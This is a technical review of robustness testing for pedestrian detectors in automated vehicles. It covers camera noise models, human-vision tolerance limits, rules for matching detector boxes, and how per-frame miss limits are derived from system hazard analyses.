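Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, measured the noise of four cameras: two in an iPhone 11 Pro and two made by Sony. They photographed an evenly lit white board in identical pairs of shots, at many exposure times and ISO settings. (ISO is the camera's sensitivity setting, and a higher ISO amplifies both the signal and its noise.) Subtracting one shot from the other removes the picture and leaves only noise. The noise variance σ² rose linearly with the average pixel value μ, following σ² = aμ + b. For the main iPhone camera at ISO 3200, this line explained 99.95% of the variation.

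The term aμ arises because photons reach each pixel at random times, so their number varies between exposures, with a variance equal to its average. The term b comes from the electronics and is present even in complete darkness. Bhatt and Kaiser say that noise of constant strength "lacks physical realism", because it includes only the electronic noise.

This straight line holds for raw sensor data, but most detectors receive processed images. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues, 2021) traces how each processing step changes the noise, using a Canon EOS 30D as its example. Gamma correction, one of these steps, applies a curve that brightens dark areas and amplifies the noise there, so the noise no longer rises steadily with brightness. A calculation for a camera with only photon noise shows how large this effect can be. The constant a is 0.0002,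 and the curve raises each value to the power of 1/2.2, a common choice.

| Raw brightness | Noise strength in the raw data | Noise strength after gamma correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0074 |
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| 0.95 | 0.0138 | 0.0064 |

In the raw data, the brightest area has more than four times as much noise as the darkest. After the curve, the noise strengths are within about 15% of each other, and the darkest area has the most noise. A constant σ may therefore be a fair approximation for processed images in good light. In poor light, electronic noise adds to the noise in dark areas, and even the straight-line noise model becomes inaccurate. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) calls photon noise plus simple Gaussian electronic noise insufficient for realistic low-light images, and lists exposure time, sensor temperature and aperture among the factors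 that a more accurate calibration has to consider.

The assumption that noise is independent across pixels and colours is less realistic. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. An error at one point then spreads to its neighbours and to the other colours. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that independent noise is good enough for raw data but not for processed images. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.89 between the colours, depending on the demosaicing method.

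*How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) attributes these correlations to the way all such methods tend towards grey. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) found correlations of about 0.48 to 0.54 in JPEG images straight from a camera.

Correlated noise is harder to average away. If the noise in the three colours of a pixel is independent, much of it cancels in the pixel's overall brightness. With a correlation of 0.5 between the colours, the brightness noise is about 40% stronger for the same σ. Correlation between neighbouring pixels has a similar effect over larger areas and produces visible blotches. A detector that combines information from many pixels may therefore perform well under independent noise but less well under the correlated noise of its own camera.

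Some cameras also alter the noise according to what is in the picture. Bhatt and Kaiser noticed that the iPhone's noise levelled off at high ISO settings, which is physically impossible in an unprocessed signal. Photographs of textured scenes taken with the same settings were much noisier than those of the blank board. They concluded that the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files, so measuring its noise on a blank surface gives too low a figure.

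The noise data that the manufacturer stores in the phone's files had the same fault. To check how much it mattered, Bhatt and Kaiser ran a noise-removal network on photographs with real noise and on clean ones to which they had added artificial noise. The more realistic the artificial noise, the closer the two scores should be. For the main iPhone camera, the scores differed by 5.33 decibels with the manufacturer's data and by 1.89 with Bhatt and Kaiser's corrected model. For the professional Sony camera, the published data were almost as good as the corrected model (a difference of 1.36 decibels against 1.31).

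The best source for σ is the camera that the vehicle will use. Testers can take two shots of the same still, textured scene, subtract one from the other, and divide the standard deviation of the difference by √2. They should do this on the images that reach the detector, in bright and dark areas and at each ISO setting that the vehicle will use. If there are too many settings to measure, they can interpolate. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) does this by fitting a curve through the noise measured at several ISO levels. If the measured noise is strongly correlated, it is better to add noise to the raw data and then run the camera's own processing on it.

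Testers also have to account for the noise that "clean" images already contain. When independent noises combine, the squares of their strengths add, so an image that already has noise of strength 0.006 needs only another 0.008 to reach a total of 0.01.

### A limit taken from human vision

Hu and colleagues base the bound on human vision instead of on cameras. A vision system in a car takes over a task from the human driver, so they require it to tolerate any image change that does not affect human recognition.

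The same σ can be obvious in one photograph and hard to see in another, so to find out how much change people tolerate, they defined a measure of visual change, Δv, from two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio is used to determine whether people can see a change at all. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, with 1 meaning that the quality is as good as the original's. Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise. A Δv near 1 means that almost none of the original's visual information is left.

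Hu and colleagues tested about 2,000 people through Amazon's online platform for paid tasks. Each person saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern to stop the brain from processing the image further, and then chose "car" or "not car". The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection, and were altered in eight ways, including Gaussian noise. For each kind of alteration, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This gave 80,000 answers, half of them for originals.

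They then sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals, and used a statistical test to find the Δv at which people's performance dropped significantly. For Gaussian noise this was 0.91 for both correct and unchanged answers. By this measure, people could still recognise cars with only 9% of the visual information left. For random colour changes, the limit was only 0.48. The results did not change noticeably when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of 60% of the images.

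The limit from such a test tends to be higher when there are fewer answers in each interval, because a real drop in performance is then harder to detect. The limit also applies only to images similar to those tested. For artificial frost, the limit for correct answers was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 photographs.

Hu and colleagues next checked whether classifiers could match people. To test ResNet50, they drew 200 batches of 50 ImageNet photographs and added Gaussian noise of random strength to each photograph, keeping Δv within 0.91. They then compared the model's results on the noisy photographs with its results on the originals.

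| Requirement | Target | Result with noise | Shortfall | Standard deviation of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness preservation | 0.9953 | 0.9908 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| Prediction preservation | 0.9960 | 0.9949 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 |

To pass with 95% confidence, the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. The sums are about 0.0145 and 0.0085, so ResNet50 did not pass either requirement. This means the test did not show that ResNet50 satisfies the requirements, which is a weaker finding than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that it does not satisfy them. Both shortfalls are smaller than one standard deviation and could be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a network would have to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the clean images, so its accuracy could rise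 by less than half a point.

None of the 13 classifiers in the study passed any of the requirements at this level of confidence. Of the six classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested with Gaussian noise, two kept their answers slightly more often than the target. The classifier with the best accuracy under noise ranked fifth for keeping its answers, so the choice between the two requirements affects the ranking here too.

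The human limit has drawbacks as a source for σ. It measures how much noise people can cope with, not how much a camera produces, and 0.91 allows heavier noise than any of the five severities in ImageNet-C. The test also mixes mild and heavy noise, so good results at low strengths can hide bad ones at high strengths. The limit may not carry over to object detection, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work, because finding a small pedestrian at the edge of a street scene is harder than recognising a car in a photograph. The limit is more useful as a ceiling, because beyond it people can no longer reliably see the object, and it is doubtful whether a system should have to find it.

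### When nobody knows the distribution

A project may have no measurements of its camera's noise, or may expect the noise to change as the camera ages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue that testers rarely know the true distribution and that the usual Gaussian or uniform noise is merely illustrative. They propose to consider a whole set W of possible distributions and to report the result for the worst of them:

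min over ω in W of P_{δ∼ω}[ f(x + δ) = y ]

Here ω is one distribution of the noise δ, and y is the true label. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which the distributions may approach without reaching.) If W contains the Gaussian distribution, the result cannot be higher than the result for Gaussian noise. It also cannot be lower than worst-case robustness, because no random noise within the bound can do more harm than the best attack. If W contains every possible distribution, including those that always produce the same change, the result equals worst-case robustness.

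Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution with a small neural network. It produces a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions at low resolution, enlarges the resulting noise to image size, and smoothly squeezes every value into the allowed range. They train the network to make the classifier fail, then measure the classifier's accuracy on new images with fresh noise, counting only images it classifies correctly without noise. The table gives results for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on CIFAR-10. This version uses the same learned distribution for all images.

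| Largest change per pixel value | Right under uniform noise | Right under the learned noise | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 (0.016) | 99.71% | 97.51% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 99.30% | 91.10% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 (0.063) | 97.26% | 73.25% | 0.05% |

Under Gaussian noise with the largest bound, the classifier was right 95.28% of the time. It could pass a test with Gaussian noise and still fail more than a quarter of the time under learned random noise with the same bound. The method enlarges the learned noise from a coarser grid, so neighbouring pixels change together. They also do so in real camera noise, although usually over much shorter distances.

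The method is less cautious than its name suggests, because a mixture of a few bell curves cannot represent every distribution. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the reported one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In theory, a distribution that can adapt to each image should do at least as much harm as one that is the same for all images. In their experiments, however, the classifier was right 84.17% of the time under the adaptive noise and 73.25% under the shared noise, so the search evidently stopped short of the worst case.

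Other versions of the method let the noise depend on the image's true label, which a sensor has no access to. Results for such noise are more relevant to attacks than to cameras. For a safety requirement, it would be better to restrict W to noise that the camera could plausibly produce, for instance noise with strengths and correlations in the measured range, so that the worst result over W is relevant to the vehicle.

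### Listing the conditions

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic list of the conditions that measurements should cover for car cameras. They sort 22 causes of degraded images into five groups and give each cause two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high".

| Group | Examples | Combinations of states |
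|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misalignment, variation in dark current | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, deteriorating lens | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, dirt, knocks | 108 |
| Environment | Extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Unstable power supply, electromagnetic interference | 24 |

Some states depend on each other. For example, a scratched lens often goes with an obstructed view. Taking this into account reduced the usage group from 144 combinations to 108. A performance requirement has to hold under each remaining combination. Shahbeigi and colleagues use the 50-metre pedestrian requirement of Gauerhof and colleagues as their example.

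The five groups together contain 252 combinations. Combining every condition in one group with every condition in the others would give more than 80 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which to test first to future work. Their position paper reports no measurements, and its expert opinions are only illustrative, so a state such as "high" does not yet correspond to any value of σ.

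For a noise test, the list mainly helps testers decide when to measure σ. Low light, heat, ageing electronics and an unstable power supply can all change the random noise, so testers should measure σ under each of them. Scratches, dirt and misalignment change the image in other ways and need their own tests. Many of the measured conditions will probably have similar noise, in which case one test can cover several of them. The test should include several noise strengths up to the highest one measured, because a detector's miss probability may not rise steadily with σ. Siedel and colleagues found classifiers that did better with a little noise than with none.

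## What counts as a miss when the system is an object detector

A detector returns a list of labeled boxes instead of a single label, so the testers need a rule for whether any box counts as finding a pedestrian marked in the image. For example, the list may contain a box around only the pedestrian's legs, or a well-placed box labeled "bicycle".

### Where noise can cause a miss

Most detectors produce their list in four steps.

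1. The network covers the image with candidate boxes. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, compare two older designs on an image of 640 × 480 pixels. RetinaNet uses a fixed grid of 163,206 boxes, while Faster R-CNN has an extra stage that selects the 1,000 most promising ones.
2. The network adjusts the edges of each candidate and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for each class.
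3. Software discards every box whose best score is below the confidence threshold. Ultralytics, the company behind many of the widely used YOLO detectors, sets this threshold to 0.25 by default.
4. Several boxes usually remain around the same object, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes any other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the next-highest box.

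Miller and colleagues traced each miss to the part of the detector that caused it. In their tests on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 33%.

| What went wrong | Share of misses, Faster R-CNN | Share of misses, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object well enough | 20.0% | 5.9% |
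| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| All well-placed boxes scored too low for every class | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Well-placed boxes scored high enough only for a wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box removed a well-placed one as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Noise can interfere at each of these points. In Faster R-CNN, it can push the candidate boxes around a faint pedestrian out of the top 1,000, though it cannot move the fixed grid of candidates in RetinaNet. It can also shift the edges of a box, raise the score for a wrong class, or lower the score for "person" from 0.27 to 0.24 when the threshold is 0.25.

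In the last step, non-maximum suppression, a tiny change in score can eliminate a well-placed box. Suppose a well-placed box scores 0.62 and a badly placed one on the same person scores 0.61. If noise reverses their order, the detector keeps the bad box and deletes the good one, even though both scores are far above the threshold. *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (2018) found that non-maximum suppression wrongly removes a significant portion of well-placed boxes, because a high class score is a poor sign of good placement.

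People who stand close together may also be missed, because the software may treat the box around the person behind as a duplicate and remove it. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, point out that a fixed overlap limit forces a trade-off between missing objects and reporting them twice. Some newer detectors don't need to remove duplicates. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still do, but that YOLO26 learns to output a single box per object.

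The shares in the table come from photographs without added noise and could differ under Gaussian noise. They changed when Miller and colleagues used images of objects seen from unusual angles, where wrong classes became the main cause of misses. Testers can measure the shares under noise by saving all boxes and scores from before the third step, which also lets them recount the misses at other thresholds without running the detector again.

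### The matching rule

Let g be the reference box, which shows where the object is, and let D(x + δ) be the final list of boxes for a noisy copy. The detector misses the object on this copy if

max { IoU(b, g) : b in D(x + δ), class(b) = class(g) } < τ

The maximum counts as 0 if the list has no box of the right class. The object is missed if no final box has both the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the reference box. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) define a disappearing object in the same way in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*.

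The IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover:

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / [ area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g) ]

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two boxes with areas of 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07.

The usual choice for τ is 0.5, which is fairly lenient. A box that covers only the upper half of a pedestrian just reaches this threshold. So does a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width, because a shift by a fraction s of the width gives an IoU of (1 − s)/(1 + s). With τ = 0.7, the largest allowed shift is 18% of the width. A car that uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate a pedestrian's distance may need the stricter value. The test's τ is separate from the overlap limit inside non-maximum suppression, although both are IoU values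 and often equal 0.5.

If a box doesn't have to overlap the object, a box anywhere in the image could count as a detection, which can be misleading. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) examined 138 video frames in which other items partly or wholly hid a household object. The detector reported the object as present in 99% of the frames, but 94% of those boxes were not on it.

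Each box should also count for only one object. If two people of the same size stand side by side, a single box around both has an IoU of 0.5 with each of them. The formula alone would count both people as found, even though the detector reported only one. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) therefore matches boxes to people in order of score and allows one box per person.

In tests under simulated smoke, rain, darkness and other harsh conditions, three person detectors for search-and-rescue drones usually failed by reporting nothing. When they did find a person, the box mostly stayed in place. If the same is true of small Gaussian noise, the confidence threshold will affect the number of misses more than τ does.

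### The labelled box or the clean-image box

To test correctness, the reference box g comes from a person who marked the object. To test prediction preservation, it comes from the detector's own output on the clean image, so an object that the detector misses there has no reference box.

Cohen and colleagues test a detector for airport runways and require its highest-scoring box to overlap the runway's labelled box sufficiently. This works for images with one runway but not for a street with several pedestrians, where the highest-scoring box can match only one of them.

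In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) start with the boxes that their detector finds on clean sonar images of harbour walls. Noise violates their requirement if it lowers a box's score below the threshold or changes its class. They set no condition on overlap, so a box could move off the wall and still pass.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) state this approach most clearly, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. The detector must find the same objects after the image is changed as it did before, with no new misses and no new false alarms. They also want noise to leave the position and size of each box unchanged. No detector could meet that requirement literally, because noise almost always shifts the coordinates a little, so a tester would have to add a tolerance such as τ.

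Hu and colleagues' own example shows a weakness of the second half. They added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 to a street scene (σ would be about 0.03 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1) and gave it to the detector YOLOv4. The detector then mislabelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed on the clean image. They count both changes as evidence that the detector is not robust, but finding the car is an improvement.

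The two references treat a marked object as follows:

| Clean image | Noisy copy | Labelled box as reference | Clean-image box as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Found | Missed | Miss | Miss |
| Missed | Missed | Miss | Not counted |
| Missed | Found | Found | Not counted, or a violation under the second half of the 2020 rule |

When the reference is the set of boxes detected on the clean images, a detector that finds nothing on those images cannot have any misses. Small placement errors can also add up. If the clean-image box is a quarter of a width too far left and the noisy-image box is a quarter of a width too far right, each has an IoU of 0.6 with the labelled box, but their IoU with each other is only 0.33. The noisy-image box then counts as a miss when compared with the clean-image box, but not when compared with the labelled box.

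The labelled box is the better reference for a safety requirement, but scoring against it counts two kinds of failure together. An old miss is an object that the detector misses on the clean image. A new miss is an object that it finds on the clean image but misses on a noisy copy. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 marked pedestrians. The detector misses 30 of them with or without noise, and misses each of the other 970 on 0.1% of the noisy copies. The overall miss rate on noisy copies is then about 3.1%, and better noise tolerance could lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

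Testers should therefore report the number of old misses and the new misses for each of the remaining objects. Old misses still count toward the verdict, because the example requirement covers every marked pedestrian. With separate counts, engineers can decide whether to work on robustness to noise or on general performance.

A single run on the clean image separates the found objects from the old misses, so the division is somewhat arbitrary near the score threshold. A pedestrian with a clean score of 0.26 counts as found and one with 0.24 counts as an old miss, yet with noise the detector may miss each of them about half the time. Testers should also run the noisy copies for the old misses and report how often the detector finds them.

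### The confidence threshold and false alarms

Very little noise can make a detector lose or regain an object whose score is close to the confidence threshold. *Albireo* (2026) describes the same effect in video, called "detector flicker", in which a visible object's score drops below the threshold for a frame and then recovers. Software that combines several frames can fill in the missing detections, but the noise test counts each miss separately.

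Distant objects are especially likely to be detected correctly but score below the threshold. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports that detectors often gave distant objects scores of only 0.3 to 0.6 even when they found them correctly. A lower threshold would keep more of these objects, but it cannot recover an object for which the network produces no usable box.

A very low confidence threshold makes a count of misses almost meaningless. *GTR* (2026) measures the speed of several YOLO detectors with a threshold of 0.001 and up to 300 boxes per image. These settings are reasonable for measuring speed, but a noise test that used them would show very few misses and many false alarms.

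The test must therefore use the threshold that the vehicle will use and set a limit on false alarms in the same noisy copies. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose each detector's threshold once, on clean images, and keep it for all other conditions because a rescue team cannot readjust it during a mission.

A simple rule counts a final box as a false alarm if it matches no marked object. Under this rule, a box with an IoU of 0.45 counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian it overlaps counts as a miss, so one badly placed box produces two errors. A second box on a pedestrian the detector has already found also counts as a false alarm. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that such duplicates are less of a problem for an automated car than false alarms scattered around the scene, and that an evaluation should separate the two kinds.

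### Which objects count

A street scene can contain a dozen pedestrians, so the test must specify whether it counts misses per image or per pedestrian. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts an image as a failure if the detector misses any pedestrian in it, whereas the example requirement sets a limit for each pedestrian. If an image shows ten pedestrians, each with a 1% chance of being missed, and the misses are independent, the detector misses at least one pedestrian in 9.6% of the noisy copies. A limit of 1% per image would therefore be about ten times as strict as a limit of 1% per pedestrian.

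Very small objects are hard to find and hard to match. Suppose the camera's horizontal field of view is 60 degrees and the image is 640 pixels wide. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, is then about 19 pixels tall and 6 pixels wide. Shifting an otherwise correct box two pixels sideways is enough to make the pedestrian count as missed at τ = 0.5, and one pixel is enough at τ = 0.7.

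The detector may also have had little training on people of this size. Jocher and colleagues explain that a common training method for YOLO detectors uses an object only if at least one point of a grid lies inside its box. The points of the finest grid are typically 8 pixels apart, so a pedestrian 6 pixels wide can fall between them and contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 uses a modified method to prevent this.

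The minimum pedestrian size in the test should follow from the distance at which the car has to react, even if the detector does badly at that distance. With this camera, a minimum height of 20 pixels would exclude a pedestrian at 50 metres, the distance at which the requirement of Gauerhof and colleagues applies.

The test needs to specify how much of a partly hidden person must be visible for the person to be included, and whether the labelled box covers the whole body or only the visible part. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's lower half and the labelled box covers the whole body, a detector that boxes only the visible half has an IoU of 0.5 at best, so it would fail every copy at τ = 0.7.

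The position of a missed object also matters. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a traffic scene in which the detector found five of nine objects. Only two of the four misses were critical for safety, but one of these was a cyclist, and the proposed safety score for the scene fell to zero. A plain count would give 56% of objects found, even if all four misses were harmless.

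Testers can count only the misses in a region around the car's path, but they have to judge where that region ends. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines three vehicles that a detector missed, one directly ahead in the same lane and two on the opposite side of the road. A measure based on braking rated all three as highly dangerous, even the oncoming ones, because it allowed for them swerving across. A measure based on steering rated none of them as dangerous, because a gentle lane change would have avoided even the vehicle ahead.

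The testers should choose the region before they see any results. They still have to mark the people outside it, so that a correct box on a distant bystander counts as neither a detection nor a false alarm.

### One pedestrian in ten noisy copies

The following example uses invented numbers. On the clean image, the detector places a box on a pedestrian with a score of 0.41 and an IoU of 0.74 with the labelled box. The table shows the corresponding box in ten noisy copies of the image, before confidence thresholding. The detector also tends to place a person box on a nearby lamp post, and the last column gives that box's score.

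| Noisy copy | Score of the pedestrian's box | IoU with the labelled box | Score of the lamp-post box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.25 and τ = 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian twice. In copy 5 the score is too low, and in copy 8 the box is too far off. Raising τ to 0.7 adds copies 4, 6 and 9, where the box is on the pedestrian but does not fit closely enough. Other thresholds give other counts:

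| Confidence threshold | Misses with τ = 0.5 | Misses with τ = 0.7 | False alarms on the lamp post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The miss rate for the same ten outputs can therefore range from 10% to 80%. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 prevents one miss but adds five false alarms.

All of these are new misses, because the clean image passes at each of the three thresholds. At a threshold of 0.45, the clean image fails, so the pedestrian becomes an old miss. At this threshold, with τ = 0.5 and the labelled box as the reference, the detector misses her in eight of the ten copies. With the clean-image box as the reference, she is excluded from the test, so the number of misses falls from seven at a threshold of 0.40 to zero at 0.45.

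## Deriving the tolerated miss rate from the hazard

A hazard analysis usually limits how often the whole vehicle may fail per hour or per journey, but a noise test measures misses per image. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how the rest of the system combines successive images and how many misses it can tolerate.

### Runway signs and a taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this conversion for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the way ahead, a neural network checks each image for the sign, and simple software raises the alert if the network detects it in enough images.

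Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert only slightly reduces the safety margin. Aviation guidance classes such a failure as minor and accepts a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system and assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network fails to detect. An aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, so the limit for failing to detect a sign during a taxi operation is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.

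The system must detect the sign within the last 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network analyses 12 images in that time, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, consecutive or not, so seven misses prevent the alert.

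If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. For n images and k required hits, the probability of too few hits is

P(fewer than k hits) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from n − k + 1 to n

Here i is the number of misses, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n images. With n = 12 and k = 6, the result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The formula then gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a network that misses the sign in one image in ten would, in theory, cause the system to miss one sign in 20,000.

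The limit on p depends heavily on the confirmation rule. If the rule required five hits, p could be as high as about 0.17, but if it required seven, p would have to stay below about 0.08. Requiring fewer hits also makes it easier for false detections to trigger an alert. Pai does not yet include false detections and therefore describes the requirements as too optimistic.

The proportion of misses in a sequence of 12 images must also not exceed 0.187, one standard deviation above the expected proportion. This seems too strict, because a network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would exceed this limit in about 11% of sequences. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent test images are needed to measure the miss rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 0.1% risk of a larger error. This calculation uses a pessimistic formula that holds for any distribution.

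Pai's calculation assumes that the camera works normally and leaves robustness to noise for future work. Pai suggests treating the limit of 0.124 as a total to divide between failures caused by disturbed inputs and all other failures. If a network already missed the sign in 10% of clean images, new misses caused by noise could then add at most 2.4 percentage points.

### Three hits in ten frames

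The same method works for the pedestrian detector. Suppose the car's software confirms a pedestrian if the detector finds that person in at least 3 of 10 successive frames. The system fails if the detector finds the person in two or fewer. With a miss probability of 0.2 per frame, the chance of exactly two hits is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, of one hit 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and of none 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

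| Miss probability per frame | Chance of fewer than 3 hits in 10 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.3 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻² |

Raising the miss probability from 0.2 to 0.3 makes a failure about 20 times as likely. If the hazard analysis allowed the system to overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, then under the formula, the miss probability could be as high as 0.206 per frame. The illustrative limit of 1% would then be far stricter than necessary. The result for 0.01, one failure in more than 200 trillion, is suspect because no real perception system is that reliable. The formula's weak point is the assumption that the misses are independent.

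### Misses that persist

Most sensor noise is new in every frame, but much of what makes a pedestrian hard to detect persists across frames. Someone in dark clothes in front of a dark wall has low contrast for as long as they stand there. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a 2025 study of pedestrian detectors, found that the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint, such as a knee or an ankle, was hidden, and 4.7 points higher when an eye, an ear or the nose was hidden. The detectors also missed people with their legs together significantly more often. Such people are often waiting at a crossing and may hold that pose for dozens of frames.

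Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A detector following a car lost it for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and had a dark surface, and then found it again. They assume the software was 99.9% confident that the car was there before the three misses, and calculate how confident it should be afterward. With a 5% miss rate, the result is 11% if misses are independent and 87.5% if they tend to persist. The 87.5% result implies that three misses in a row have a probability of about 0.7%, more than 50 times the 0.0125% that independence would give.

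The effect on the rule requiring three hits in ten frames can be much larger. In each row of the following table, the detector misses 20% of pedestrians per frame on average, and only the distribution of the misses differs.

| Miss probability of individual pedestrians | Chance of fewer than 3 hits in 10 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.2 for everyone | 0.008% |
| 0.15 for 90% of them, 0.65 for the other 10% | 2.6% |
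| 0 for 80% of them, 1 for the other 20% | 20% |

Even the moderate mixture makes a failure more than 300 times as likely, and nearly all of the failures involve pedestrians who are hard to detect. An average miss rate is therefore not enough to calculate how often the system will fail.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a runway are not independent, but argues that engineers may still assume independence to set the requirement, as long as they do not rely on it to verify the finished system. This argument is only partly convincing, because a network that always finds 90% of the signs and never finds the rest meets the required per-image miss probability of 0.1 but fails on 10% of the signs, 500 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai also requires engineers to verify the limit for whole signs, which would expose such a network. However, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate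 is below the limit, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure.

### A tracker that loses a car

Many vehicles have a tracker, software that keeps a record of detected objects and predicts their movement when the detector misses them for a few frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes a tracker in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In its example, an automated car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and a lidar detector delivers ten frames per second.

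The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses. The automated car may then stop braking and even accelerate. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that, in the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds beginning 19.65 metres from the stopped car leads to a crash. That is five more frames, so at least 14 misses are needed to cause a crash.

An approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues use the binomial formula to calculate the chance of 14 or more misses in those frames, whether consecutive or not. This is cautious because the tracker would bridge most scattered misses. They measured the miss rate separately for crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

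| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The chance is about 10⁻⁴ per approach, weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there. The margin is so wide because there were only 67 test frames, so collecting more may be the cheapest way to improve this safety case.

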